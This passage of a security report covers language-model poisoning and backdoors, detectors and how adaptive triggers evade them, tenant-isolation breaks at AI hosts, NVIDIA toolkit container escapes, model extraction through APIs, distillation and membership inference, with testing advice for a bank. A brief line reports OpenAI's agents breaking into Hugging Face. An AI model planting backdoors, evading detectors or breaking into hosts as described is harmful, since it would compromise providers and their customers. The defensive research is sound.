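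Evidence is mixed on whether larger models are more vulnerable to poisoned training data. Hu and colleagues' attack worked on 13.1% of prompts at 0.6 billion parameters and 92.7% at 4 billion. Graf and colleagues planted a preference for one company over its rival, with no trigger, and found that larger models kept less of it after fine-tuning. About 40% of the effect remained at 65 million parameters and under 15% at 709 million. One possible reason for the difference is that ordinary fine-tuning affects a model's general opinions but almost never includes a backdoor's trigger, so it doesn't correct the behavior the trigger sets off. Both studies used models far smaller than the largest commercial ones.

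### How a red team can demonstrate poisoning safely

Carlini and colleagues demonstrated the attack in two experiments, without sending altered images to anyone else. In the first, they bought expired domains from each dataset's list, answered every image request with a "not found" error, and counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. In the second, they replaced 1,000 images (0.00025% of the total) in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a model on it. The model misclassified the chosen image in 60% of cases.

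The bank's testers need to divide their tests in a similar way, with an extra step in the middle. The marker file they left in storage proves only that they could write there. To show that an altered record would reach the model, they can send a tagged, synthetic payment through a copy of the data-cleaning steps and check whether it comes through. To show that altered records would affect the model, they have to train a replica.

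An attacker with write access to the training data may still fail to affect the model, because a filter may drop the poisoned record or the clean data may outweigh it. A poisoning test that works on a replica also doesn't show that an attacker could reach the real data. The bank should still remove an unnecessary write permission as soon as the testers find it, without waiting for a training experiment. The experiment is useful for harder decisions, such as whether 50 suspicious labels justify discarding a model.

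For the replica, the testers should choose a harmless behaviour and a trigger that no customer would type by accident. Souly and colleagues' second experiment is a good example, in which the trigger made an English-language model switch to German. The researchers reported how often the trigger worked, how often the model behaved normally without it, and how often it behaved normally when given a similar but wrong trigger. As before, the testers should compare the results with those from replicas trained on the original labels.

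Hu and colleagues' results show that a single training run can be misleading. Their 10.5% is an average over three runs, one of which reached 20.0%, so the other two averaged less than 6%. A team that trained only once could easily have reported about double or half the average. After testing, the testers should delete the poisoned replicas so that nobody deploys one by mistake.

### Provenance records and filters

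A provenance record lists where each piece of data came from, when the developer collected it, who changed it, and its hash. It works well against later tampering. By comparing hashes, a developer would detect images swapped on an expired domain, and the bank would detect labels changed after the investigators finished.

Enforcing hashes on web data discards harmless content because legitimate pages change too. About nine months after LAION-400M's release, Carlini and colleagues found that 183 million of its roughly 400 million images had been modified, and none of the changes they sampled looked malicious. A strict check would have discarded nearly half the dataset. The bank's own labels don't have this problem because they should change rarely and for a recorded reason.

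A hash also can't show that a document hadn't already been poisoned when the developer first collected it. But if the developer later learns that a source is poisoned, it can use provenance records to find every model trained on that source. Without the records, it may have to treat all its models as suspect.

Ordinary filters do little against poison. Zhang and colleagues ran Poison Fountain's code through the filters that prepared the training data for StarCoder2, a code-writing model. The filters passed 93.6% of it, compared with 95.0% of real code. Another anti-AI tool produces nonsense text, and a trivial change in punctuation raised the share that passed a set of filters from 16.4% to 91.9%. These filters check whether a document looks well formed, not whether it is true. Graf and colleagues' filters removed about 94% of the pages with poisoned comments, but also about 93% of the pages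 with natural ones, so the poison made little difference to what they removed.

A filter for poisoned documents would have to be extremely good. If it caught 99% of them, an attacker who needed 250 to get through would need 25,000 to reach the filter, which might be possible with automated posting. Hu and colleagues also found that poison written as ordinary technical prose worked better than fake conversations, which are easier to spot.

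Some developers use a model to rewrite web text before training on it. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed gibberish attacks but left about two-thirds of the false or slanted claims.

### Whether retraining removes a backdoor

Further training on clean data sometimes weakens a backdoor. When Souly and colleagues continued training a model with the language-switching backdoor, the backdoor faded slowly, at a speed that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data. Hu and colleagues' backdoor barely changed during the later stages of clean training. The trigger worked on 92.0% of prompts after the first stage and 92.7% after the last. Methods designed to remove backdoors do better in some tests, but a developer who doesn't know the trigger can't easily check that the backdoor is gone.

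Starting again from the clean snapshot is more reliable. The bank's weekly retraining isn't a defence by itself, because each Sunday's job reintroduces the backdoor if the altered labels are still in the data.

### Detecting a backdoor in a finished model

*Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (2026) divides detectors into those that examine a model before deployment and those that examine its inputs or outputs during use.

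In February 2026, Microsoft (2026) described a scanner of the first kind. Backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that planted the backdoor, so the scanner gets the model to output fragments of its training data, picks out suspicious strings, and tests each one as a possible trigger. A trigger tends to draw the model's attention regardless of the rest of the prompt and to make its output unusually predictable. Part of a trigger is often enough to activate the backdoor, so the scanner doesn't have to recover the whole string.

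*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner found 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. With so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could still be 20%. Microsoft says the scanner needs the model's weights and works less well when the trigger leads to varied outputs, such as insecure code. The scanner may also depend too much on memorisation. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) found only weak signs that a backdoored model of their own had memorised its poisoned training data.

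Haselhorst and colleagues instead train a trusted public model to imitate the suspect model's internal calculations on ordinary prompts. The copy never sees the trigger, so it doesn't learn the hidden behaviour, and the two models disagree most on prompts close to the trigger. This gives an investigator a ranked list of topics to look into, though not necessarily the trigger itself. In their tests, an attacker who knew about the method couldn't evade it without weakening the backdoor, but the researchers tried only one way of evading it.

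Other detectors have failed against attackers who adapt. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) presents a method that reads part of the trigger from the weights, without running the model. It succeeded on all 14 ordinary backdoors but on none of the 16 designed to evade it. Evading the method did not weaken the trigger, which still worked every time in the eight models checked for this. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) describes a trigger that depends on the input's length rather than its wording, which an existing scanner missed.

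Like the log search for overwritten models, detectors that check each input can produce more false alarms than staff can review. *LoRAScan* (2026) reports that its detector for adapters rejected 98.49% of triggered inputs and accepted 96.59% of clean ones. At that rate, a service with 100,000 clean requests a day would wrongly reject about 3,400 of them.

Finding the part of a model that recognises a backdoor's trigger doesn't necessarily let you disable the backdoor. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied harmless language-switching backdoors and found that internal features which detected the trigger almost perfectly didn't always control what the model did next.

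A bank that uses a scanner should have its testers plant a harmless backdoor in a replica and see whether the scanner finds it. The testers should then read how the scanner works and plant a second backdoor, which the bank should expect the scanner to miss. Controls outside the model are a better last defence because they don't depend on finding the trigger. Hu and colleagues recommend checking an agent's commands before they run and requiring a person to confirm risky ones. For the fraud model, the fixed limits and human review that the bank added for large payments would also stop a triggered payment large enough to reach them.

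## Breaking the separation between customers of a hosted AI service

If the bank moves its fraud model to an AI-as-a-service provider, the model may run on the same machine as another customer's, and that customer could be an attacker who signed up with a credit card. Tenant isolation is meant to keep each customer from reaching another's data or models. An attacker who gets past it can reach the bank's model without stealing a bank login, altering the training data or persuading anyone at the bank to load a file.

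### How customers share machines

Providers commonly run many customers' work on each machine, because giving every customer a whole machine would leave expensive processors idle for much of the day. They usually put each job in a container, a group of programs that can access only its own files and the parts of the network the provider allows. Containers start quickly and use little memory because they share the machine's kernel, the core of the operating system that controls memory, files and hardware. Sharing the kernel is also their main weakness, since anyone who takes over the kernel controls every container on the machine.

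Each container starts from an image, a package that holds the model, its code and the software libraries it needs. A container registry stores the images. When the bank deploys a new version, the provider builds an image, saves it in the registry and downloads it to whichever machine has room.

Providers link their machines into clusters, and many use a program called Kubernetes to decide where each container runs. Kubernetes can group several containers into a pod, where they share one network connection. It also stores passwords and keys, called secrets, and gives them to the containers that need them.

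The machines need credentials too, for example to fetch images. On the large clouds, a machine gets them from the metadata service, an internal address that requires no password because only software on that machine should be able to reach it. But a customer's container also runs on that machine, so unless the provider blocks the address, the customer can request the machine's credentials and use them.

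The risk to other customers is greater because customers can supply code as well as data. Many model files can run code when loaded, and a training job runs its owner's code by design, so a provider has to assume that any customer may run any program.

### Wiz's three investigations

In 2024, Wiz published investigations of Hugging Face, Replicate and SAP AI Core. Replicate hosts customers' models and runs them on request. SAP, a business software company, offers AI Core as a service for training and running models. In each investigation, the researchers started with an ordinary customer's access.

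| Service | Access it needs | Control that fails | What the attacker can reach | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, running models | An account that can upload a model | Containers can reach the metadata service | The cluster's secrets | Block containers from the metadata service |
| Hugging Face, building applications | An account that can build an application | The internal registry lets any build overwrite any image | Other customers' images | Require a login and limit each build to its own images |
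| Replicate | An account that can upload a model | The model shares a network with a trusted program that sends unencrypted messages | Other customers' prompts and results | Remove network privileges and encrypt the messages |
| SAP AI Core | An account that can create AI projects | Network rules exempt one user account, and internal services need no login | Customers' code, data, models and cloud keys | Reserve the exempt account and require logins inside the network |

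### Hugging Face's metadata service and registry

Wiz took a copy of GPT-2, a small public language model, altered its pickle file to run Wiz's code, and uploaded it to Hugging Face as a private model. Hugging Face scanned pickle files and labelled suspicious ones, but would still run a model it had labelled dangerous.

The code ran in a pod on a cluster hosted by Amazon. From there, the researchers could reach the metadata service and obtain the machine's identity, which they exchanged for the machine's rights on the cluster. They also needed the cluster's name, which they found after a few wrong guesses in a label that the machine's identity let them read. They could then list the cluster's pods and read secrets.

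Wiz recommends a setting that limits how many network hops a reply from the metadata service can travel. With a limit of one, the reply reaches the machine but expires before it reaches a container. Wiz describes the unsafe setting as fairly common and had already built a public hacking exercise around it.

Mandiant, another security company, found a similar weakness in Microsoft's Azure Kubernetes Service, which isn't specific to AI. A program in a pod could download the file used to set up the machine it ran on, extract credentials from it and read all the cluster's secrets. Microsoft has fixed the weakness.

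Wiz's second route went through Spaces, where Hugging Face hosts small AI applications. The customer supplies a Dockerfile, a list of steps for building an image. Wiz found the finished application well confined, but the build steps ran in a different environment, connected to an internal registry that also served other customers. Wiz could have downloaded or overwritten any image on that registry, so an attacker could have replaced another customer's application with an altered one. Testers should examine the build stage separately, because a test of only the running application would have found good isolation.

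### Replicate's shared network

Wiz's *The risk in malicious AI models* describes an attack on Replicate, a better-defended service. The researchers packaged a malicious model in Replicate's format and gained control of their container, but the container had no special rights on the machine and no credentials for the cluster.

The model's container shared a network connection with a second container, which ran a trusted program called the director. The director passed instructions to the model and reported back to the rest of Replicate. Wiz could see the director's unencrypted traffic to a central queue that held many customers' prompts and results. The queue required a password, which Wiz couldn't find. But the director had already logged in, so the researchers inserted their own messages into its open connection, and the queue accepted them.

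To demonstrate the risk without touching another customer's data, the researchers submitted a request from a second account of their own. They changed the queued request so that Replicate would send updates about it to their server. The server received the prompt and the result, and could alter the result. Other testers can also use two of their own accounts to show that one account can affect another.

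The attack depended on two faults, according to *Shared network vulnerability disclosure* on Replicate's blog (nickstenning, philandstuff and zeke, 2024). The model's container had privileges that let it inspect and inject raw network traffic, and the traffic was readable. Replicate already knew that it needed to encrypt the traffic, but thought it had more time because the network kept the containers apart. It had missed that the model and the director were on the same network. It is often sensible to delay one defence because another exists, but the existing defence should be tested first.

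### How one gap at SAP opened the internal network

SAP AI Core lets customers submit training jobs, so Wiz could run its own code without exploiting a flaw. At first the code could reach almost nothing. SAP routed all the pod's network traffic through a proxy program beside the customer's container. SAP also checked each job's settings and refused dangerous ones, such as a request to run as the machine's administrator.

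Wiz's *SAPwned* describes two risky settings that the check allowed. One let the customer's container see the proxy's running programs, and Wiz used it to copy an access token for the server that configures the cluster's proxies. The other let the customer run the job under any user account except the administrator's, which SAP had blocked. The rule that sends traffic through the proxy exempts traffic from the proxy's own user account, because that traffic would otherwise loop back to the proxy. Wiz ran its job under that account, so the network restrictions no longer applied.

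The researchers could now scan SAP's internal network, and the token let them read configurations that described it. Several services there answered without asking for a login:

- A logging server displayed its settings, including keys to a storage area with logs from SAP's services and customers' pods.
- Six file shares held customers' code and training data in folders sorted by customer number. Anyone on the network could read or change the files.
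- Tiller, a server that installs software on the cluster, revealed passwords for SAP's internal stores of images and packages. It also accepted instructions. Wiz had it install a package with administrator rights over the whole cluster.

As cluster administrator, Wiz could reach other customers' running jobs and the secrets they had given SAP, some of which gave access to systems outside SAP. Wiz's own test account had stored keys to an Amazon account, an SAP database and an image registry, and the researchers read all of them. The bank could limit such damage by giving its provider a key that only allows reading one folder of training data.

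Wiz thinks stronger controls on the internal services could have reduced a complete takeover to a minor incident. That seems right, because those services didn't require a login. A provider can look for the same weakness with little effort by lifting the network restrictions on one test container and recording which internal services respond to it. In this assumed-breach exercise, the testers don't have to find a gap in the restrictions first.

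### Repairs and replies

Wiz reported the Replicate flaw in January 2024. Replicate first started encrypting its internal traffic, which takes time. Wiz then advised removing the containers' network privileges if possible, and Replicate did so on 2 February, less than 24 hours after that conversation and just over two weeks after the first report. By 20 February it was also encrypting all internal traffic from model pods. nickstenning and colleagues found no evidence that anyone but Wiz had known about the flaw or used it.

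SAP took longer, completing its repairs 111 days after the first report. Wiz reported its findings on 25 January 2024, and SAP fixed the first flaw and replaced the exposed secrets on 16 February. Twelve days later, Wiz retested the service and bypassed the fix using two new flaws. Without that retest, both companies might have thought the problem was solved. SAP deployed fixes for all the flaws on 15 May, and Wiz published its findings in July. SAP's response is known mainly through Wiz, which reports that SAP acknowledged the repairs on its website and did not consider its leaked service logs sensitive.

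Neither Wiz nor Hugging Face has said when Wiz reported the flaws to Hugging Face or when they were fixed. Wiz published its findings on 4 April, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Wiz Discovers Flaws in GenAI Models Enabling Customer Data Theft*. Hugging Face replied that it had resolved all the issues. It said it still accepted pickle files because many people use them for low-risk work, so it had chosen to scan them, warn users and separate the areas where models run. It called this a burden on its engineers and left open the possibility of dropping pickle later.

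### One NVIDIA component behind many providers

Each of those providers had made its own mistakes, but most also rely on the same third-party software. A container needs software to connect it to a machine's GPUs, the processors that run most large models. On machines with NVIDIA GPUs, that software is usually the NVIDIA Container Toolkit. The toolkit runs with administrator rights on the host (the machine underneath the containers) while handling an image that a customer supplied, so a flaw in it can let the customer's code escape its container. The same malicious image may work at every provider running a vulnerable version, however carefully each has set up its network.

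Wiz reported the first such flaw, in NVIDIA's container toolkit, on 1 September 2024, and NVIDIA released a fix on 25 September, according to *Nvidia Container Vulnerability Allowing Complete Host Takeover Affects 35% of Cloud Environments* (Apostol, 2024). The toolkit checked that every file path in an image stayed inside the container, then mounted the files one at a time. Mounting the first file could change where the second file's path led, and the toolkit didn't check again. An attacker could craft an image that exploited this to gain access to the host's whole file system.

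Ben-Sasson and Riancho, two Wiz researchers, describe using the flaw against Replicate and DigitalOcean. On the host at Replicate, they found the password for the central queue, which again gave them access to customers' prompts and results. The February 2024 repairs had stopped a model from interfering with the director's traffic, but someone with access to the host could still read the password. At DigitalOcean, they found Kubernetes credentials that worked across a cluster of more than 700 machines, which exposed customers' models, source code and secrets. Both companies would have been safer if each machine had held credentials only for the work it was running.

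Wiz estimated that the flaw affected more than 35% of cloud environments, including those of companies that run only images they built themselves. Attackers would first have to get a malicious image into such a company, whereas a hosting provider accepts images from anyone with an account.

The first fix was incomplete. iThome's *容器逃逸*, a Taiwanese news page on container escapes, reported in February 2025 that Wiz and NVIDIA had since worked together on a full fix.

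Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* describes a second flaw, from 2025, that was simpler to exploit. When a container starts, the toolkit runs a helper program on the host. The helper accepted settings from the customer's image, including one that can make a program load extra code. Wiz demonstrated the flaw at a hacking contest that May and won $30,000, according to Zero Day Initiative's *Pwn2Own Berlin 2025* (2025). NVIDIA published its security bulletin on 15 July. The contest's organiser notes in *(Pwn2Own) NVIDIA Container Toolkit Environment Variable Handling Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability* (2025) that an attacker must already be able to run code on the machine. That is a real obstacle at most companies, but a hosting provider's customers pay to run code on its machines.

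*Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (Childs, 2026) reports that in May 2026 a researcher from IBM X-Force exploited the toolkit with a single bug and won $50,000. A second team tried and failed. On 1 July, a toolkit flaw that may or may not be the same bug became public. Like the 2024 flaw, it involved a gap between checking something and using it. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260* lists every version up to 1.19.0 as affected and 1.19.1 as fixed. AWS's *CVE-2026-24260* (2026) dates Amazon Linux's fix to 20 July, nearly three weeks after the disclosure. During such a delay, attackers can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw.

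Serious flaws in three successive years suggest that there will be more. Providers should install updates quickly and also plan for a customer escaping a container before an update exists.

### How strong the evidence is

We know the flaws were real because Replicate has published its own explanation, Hugging Face has confirmed that Wiz ran code on its systems, and independent judges watched the 2025 toolkit attack.

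How much customer data Wiz reached is less clear. TechTarget's *Wiz researchers hacked into leading AI infrastructure providers* (2024) quotes Ben-Sasson: "We accessed millions of confidential AI artifacts". Wiz's written accounts describe less access. At Replicate, the researchers read a request from their own second account. At SAP, they read several of SAP's own keys, but the only customer cloud keys they describe reading were their own. They also listed other customers' folders on SAP's file shares, but Wiz states that nobody compromised customer data. "Accessed" therefore probably means that the researchers could have opened the files, not that they copied them.

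No public evidence shows criminals using any of these routes, but a provider can find only what its logs record. Someone who had used the Replicate route earlier would have sent messages through the director's own connection, and ordinary logs might have recorded them as the director's. Attackers are interested in such companies. TechTarget notes that Hugging Face detected suspicious activity in Spaces in June 2024 and had to reset keys and tokens. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, but neither event shows that anyone used Wiz's routes.

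Wiz also sells cloud security, so alarming findings help its business. In its post responding to the research, Hugging Face announced that it had started using Wiz's products. The Hacker News (2025) describes Wiz as owned by Google, which competes with these hosts, though the 2024 investigations predate the purchase. These interests are a reason for caution about Wiz's estimates of how many companies are at risk. They matter less for the individual flaws, which the affected companies repaired.

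Microsoft (2024) credits Wiz and Tenable, a rival security company, with reporting a related problem in April 2024. Outsiders could make Azure Machine Learning send requests to its own internal addresses. Microsoft had mitigations in place by 9 May and found no sign of exploitation.

Wiz's attacks succeeded against all three services in its 2024 series. Even with a random sample of three, a standard 95% confidence interval for the share of similar services with such flaws would run from 29% to 100%. Wiz didn't choose the services at random, and companies are more likely to publish successful attacks than failed ones. The investigations are good evidence that capable providers made these mistakes in 2024, but they can't show how common such mistakes are now.

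### Stronger isolation and its cost

Ami Luttwak, Wiz's co-founder, told TechTarget that containers aren't a secure enough barrier between customers. The toolkit flaws support his claim, but the three 2024 investigations are weaker evidence than they seem, because Wiz didn't need to break the container itself in any of them. The researchers instead used a metadata service, a registry, a shared network and an exempt user account. An attacker inside a stronger container could still have overwritten other customers' images if that container could connect to Hugging Face's registry.

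The designs below differ in what customers continue to share. The costs are general engineering expectations, and they vary with the work.

| Design | What customers share | What an attacker needs to get out | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Container | The host's kernel | A flaw in the kernel or in a helper such as NVIDIA's toolkit, or a bad setting | Very little |
| Sandboxed container, such as gVisor | The host's kernel, behind a program that handles most requests | Usually a flaw in that program and another in the kernel | Slower work for some programs, and some that won't run |
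| Virtual machine | The hardware and the host software that runs virtual machines | A flaw in that host software | Memory for a second kernel, and less flexible use of GPUs |
| Dedicated machine | The provider's network, storage and management services | A flaw or stolen credential in those services | Paying for idle hardware |

Ben-Sasson and Riancho recommend gVisor or virtual machines in addition to containers. gVisor handles most of a container's requests itself, so fewer reach the host's kernel. It helps less with GPU work because it has to pass many requests on to NVIDIA's driver.

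A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own kernel. If the provider gives each customer a virtual machine and runs the containers inside it, a customer who exploits the Container Toolkit gains control only of their own virtual machine. The extra kernel uses little memory compared with a model that occupies tens of gigabytes. GPUs are harder to share this way, because the provider generally has to assign each virtual machine a whole GPU or a fixed slice of one, and can't easily give unused capacity to another customer.

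Dedicated hardware costs far more than shared hardware for small or irregular work. The highest rental price in Oligo's ShadowRay report, $858,480 a year, comes to $98 an hour. Suppose the machine has eight GPUs and the bank needs one of them for two hours a day. If the provider can sell the rest of the machine's capacity, the bank's share costs $24.50 a day. Renting the whole machine for those two hours costs $196, and keeping it all day costs $2,352. A bank that used all eight GPUs around the clock would pay nothing extra for dedicated hardware.

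Containers look weaker in 2026 than they did in 2024. Cybernews' *Onslaught of Linux kernel bugs forces cyber pros to rethink security boundaries* quotes a count of 5,976 flaws published in the Linux kernel since the start of the year. The count comes from Depthfirst, which sells AI-based security, and it overstates the danger because the kernel's maintainers give a catalogue number to almost any bug fix that might affect security. An AI system from the company XBOW found a flaw that a program can exploit only if it has permission to administer the network. Replicate removed that privilege and one other from its model containers in 2024. Removing privileges that a model doesn't need can therefore protect a provider against flaws that nobody has found yet.

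Virtual machines have flaws too. SC Media's *Linux bug dormant for 16 years can cause a VM escape* describes Januscape, a bug that let an attacker break out of a virtual machine and take over the host. Most standard set-ups didn't run the faulty code. The bug mainly affected hosts that let customers run one virtual machine inside another, so a provider that doesn't need that feature should turn it off.

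A flaw disclosed in October 2026 is more worrying because it worked against a live service. Vercel, a hosting company, runs each customer's code in a small virtual machine and had invited researchers to attack the system. The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026) reports that Paulos Yibelo of the security firm pwn.ai, working with GPT-5.6 Sol, found that specially made network packets could each return about 32 bytes of the host's memory. At 100,000 packets a second, that would be about 3 megabytes a second, though some of it might be repeated or useless. Yibelo also crashed a host and took control of one, but only on his own machines. Vercel said nobody in the challenge had shown they could read a customer's files or secrets.

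Data can still leak between customers on separate machines, because the machines and disks are later reused by other customers. SC Media's *Cloudflare Containers vulnerability allowed data leakage* describes a service that returned deleted disk space to a shared pool without wiping it. A paying customer could recover up to 60 kilobytes of an earlier customer's data, including pieces of databases. Cloudflare turned wiping back on and found no evidence that unauthorised people had exploited the flaw. Customers may also learn about one another from how quickly a shared service responds, even if its isolation works as designed.

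A separate virtual machine is probably a reasonable choice for the bank's fraud model if the network rules are enforced outside it. At SAP, the customer's code ran beside the proxy and could adopt its identity. Code inside a virtual machine can't adopt the identity of a firewall on the host unless it first breaks out of the virtual machine.

The bank can't test its provider's isolation without the provider's consent. It can ask whether image builds get the same separation as running models, which credentials each host holds, and how quickly the provider installs updates to the Container Toolkit. If the provider agrees to a test, the bank's testers can open two accounts, put a harmless marker in one and try to read it from the other.

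## Attacks through the public interface of a hosted model

A customer can learn a good deal through normal use of a hosted model, without escaping a container. Each answer contains some information about the model, and the time it takes to arrive may reveal what other customers have been asking. The provider also charges for answers, so anyone who steals a customer's API key can run up that customer's bill.

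Suppose the bank sells its fraud score to online shops. A shop sends the details of a payment and receives the probability that the payment is fraudulent. A fraud ring that runs a small shop can sign up like any other shop.

### Solving for a model's weights

Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, showed how few queries it can take to extract a model, that is, to reconstruct it from its answers. Their simplest target was logistic regression, a common type of model for yes-or-no questions. It multiplies each of the input's d features by a weight, adds the results and a constant b, and turns the total into a probability p:

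p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d + b))

Anyone can reverse the last step:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d + b

The attacker chose the x values and received p, so only the d weights and the constant are unknown. Each answer gives one linear equation, so d + 1 answers are enough to find the weights and the constant, provided that no equation follows from the others.

Suppose the fraud model has two features. The first, x₁, is the payment amount in thousands of dollars, and the second, x₂, is 1 for a payment abroad and 0 for a domestic one. The ring needs three queries.

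| Payment | Probability returned | ln(p / (1 − p)) | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000, domestic | 0.09975 | −2.2 | w₁ + b = −2.2 |
| $2,000, domestic | 0.19782 | −1.4 | 2w₁ + b = −1.4 |
| $1,000, abroad | 0.33181 | −0.7 | w₁ + w₂ + b = −0.7 |

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives w₁ = 0.8, and subtracting it from the third gives w₂ = 1.5, which makes the constant −3. If the bank blocks payments whose probability is above 0.5, which means a total above zero, the ring now knows it can send up to $3,750 at home or $1,875 abroad.

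Tramèr and colleagues extracted logistic regression models exactly with 41 queries on average and 113 at most, for less than ten cents at Google's prices. The cost doesn't depend on how much data the owner used for training. They also attacked models in their own accounts on the live Amazon and BigML services. Copying a small neural network with 2,225 parameters took 11,125 queries, and the copy agreed with the original on more than 99.9% of inputs.

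Returning only "block" or "approve" makes extraction harder. The average number of queries needed to extract a logistic regression model rose to about 2,050, which is still feasible. The ring needs far fewer because it only wants to know the limits. By halving the range each time, it can find a limit below $10,000 to the nearest dollar in 14 queries. Hiding the probability is therefore a better defense against model extraction than against fraud.

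Rounding the probability is an even weaker defense. In their tests, rounding to four or five decimal places had no effect, and with rounding to two or three, the attack still worked far better than one that used only labels. If the bank rounded the three answers above to two decimal places, the ring would calculate limits of $3,710 and $1,873.

### Recovering one layer of a language model

The model-stealing survey *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (2022) reports that attacks of this kind take one to four queries per parameter. Nobody has extracted a whole large language model this way, because these models have billions of parameters and their equations aren't linear. But in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues recovered the last layer of two commercial models.

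A language model chooses its next token by giving every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. It first computes a shorter list of h numbers, which the last layer expands into one score per token. GPT-4's vocabulary has about 100,000 tokens, while h is usually a few thousand. Every list of scores is therefore a weighted sum of the same h patterns. If an attacker collects more than h complete lists, each new one will be a weighted sum of earlier ones, and the number of linearly independent lists equals h. The same calculation gives the layer's weights multiplied by an unknown h × h matrix.

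The researchers knew of no service that returned complete lists. OpenAI's service gave probabilities for the five most likely tokens and let customers make chosen tokens more or less likely by adding a bias to their scores. The researchers used the bias to push four tokens at a time into the top five, alongside a fixed reference token, and then subtracted it to recover the original scores. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and an h of 2,048, this takes about 26 million queries (2,048 × 50,000 ÷ 4).

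The queries needed to extract the last layer cost $4 for OpenAI's Ada model and $12 for Babbage. The researchers also found the hidden dimension, h, of GPT-3.5 Turbo, but withheld it at OpenAI's request. They estimated that extracting that model's last layer would cost $2,000 to $8,000, depending on the version, and did not do so. OpenAI had approved the tests in advance and confirmed the results.

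OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to prevent the attack or make it more expensive. Carlini and colleagues do not specify these changes, but they suggest several possible defenses. A provider could refuse to return probabilities when a request includes a bias, which would make the attack about ten times as expensive. Replacing the bias with a list of forbidden tokens would stop the attack. Both defenses would inconvenience developers who use the bias to keep output in a required form.

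The stolen layer has no immediate practical use, and the researchers saw no obvious way to extend the attack to other layers. The survey *Preserving Privacy in Large Language Models* (2024) mentions that such an attack can reveal whether a provider has updated its model.

### Distillation campaigns

A competitor usually wants a model's abilities more than its exact weights. In distillation, a developer trains a new model on another model's answers. The new model can have a different design and size, and it needn't match the original on every input. Companies routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions, but many providers forbid customers from distilling the provider's models to build a competing one.

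Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude models. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The average was fewer than 700 per account, which many honest customers would exceed.

OpenAI had made a similar complaint about DeepSeek in a 12 February letter to a congressional committee. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* quotes the letter's description of "third-party routers", which hide where a request comes from, and networks of unauthorised resellers.

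More accusations followed in September. *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the National Security Agency and others issued an advisory on 8 September, and that Anthropic separately attributed campaigns to seven China-based labs. *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (ClawBeat, 2026), a second-hand summary, attributes 151 million exchanges to one Alibaba campaign, more than nine times February's total for all three companies. On 30 September, OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation, according to *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026).

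*Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?* (Liu, 2026) reported in February that CNN had asked the three companies for comment and that DeepSeek had not yet responded publicly to OpenAI's allegations. In September, China warned of "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models (Martindale, 2026, *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*).

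Large-scale copying of answers seems likely, since several accusers describe it, but its effect is much less certain. The number of exchanges doesn't measure how much of a model's ability came from them. EconoTimes notes that the disclosures do not quantify distillation's role in China's wider AI sector. The accusers hold the logs and compete with the accused. Anthropic also used its findings to argue for chip export controls, a policy it already supported. Computer Weekly notes that the American companies have been widely accused of training on others' data without permission.

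### Membership inference and memorised data

An attacker may care more about the training data than the model. In membership inference, the attacker already has a record and wants to know whether the developer trained the model on it. If a bank trained a model only on payments by customers under investigation, learning that a payment was in the data would reveal that the customer who made it was under investigation.

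Membership inference attacks test whether a particular record was in a model's training data. They work because models tend to be more confident about examples they trained on. The attacker checks whether the model is unusually confident about the record, ideally by comparing it with similar models trained without that record, because some records are easy for any model.

The most useful measure is the share of true members that the attack finds at a fixed, low false-alarm rate. Suppose the ring has 100,000 candidate payments, 1,000 of which were in the training data, and its attack finds 100 of those. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the others, the 990 false matches far outnumber the true ones. If it finds the same 100 at a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, there are only about 10 false matches, so the ring can trust its list.

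Recovering memorised data is more ambitious, because the attacker wants text they don't already have. Researchers often give a model the first 50 tokens of a training passage and count how often it continues with exactly the next 50. This is a good test for a developer who has the training data, but it probably overstates what an outsider can do, since the outsider may not know how the passage begins and can't easily tell a real phone number from an invented one.

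If the bank trains a chatbot on customers' conversations, its testers can plant a random code in a replica's training data. They then rank every possible code from most to least likely, using the probability the trained model assigns to each. The planted code's exposure is log₂(number of possible codes) − log₂(the planted code's rank). With a million possible codes, a planted code that ranks first has an exposure of about 20, while one in the middle of the list, where it might fall by chance, has an exposure of 1.

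Extracting a model can make it easier to recover its training data. Tramèr and colleagues studied a face-recognition model trained on 40 people. Reconstructing a recognisable face for each person by querying the model directly would have taken about 800,000 queries. Instead, they used 41,216 queries to make a close copy, then reconstructed all 40 faces from the copy offline. Each result was the image the model most strongly linked to a person, which may not match any training photograph.

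Differential privacy, a training method that limits how much any one record can affect the model, helps against attacks on training data, but it doesn't prevent model extraction. In the extreme case, a logistic regression with all its weights set to zero reveals nothing about its training data, but an attacker can still recover those weights.

### Timing leaks from shared caches

Processing a long prompt takes time, so many services cache the intermediate calculations and reuse them when another prompt begins with the same text. The response to the second prompt then starts sooner. If customers share this cache, an attacker may be able to infer from a fast response that somebody else recently sent the same opening text.

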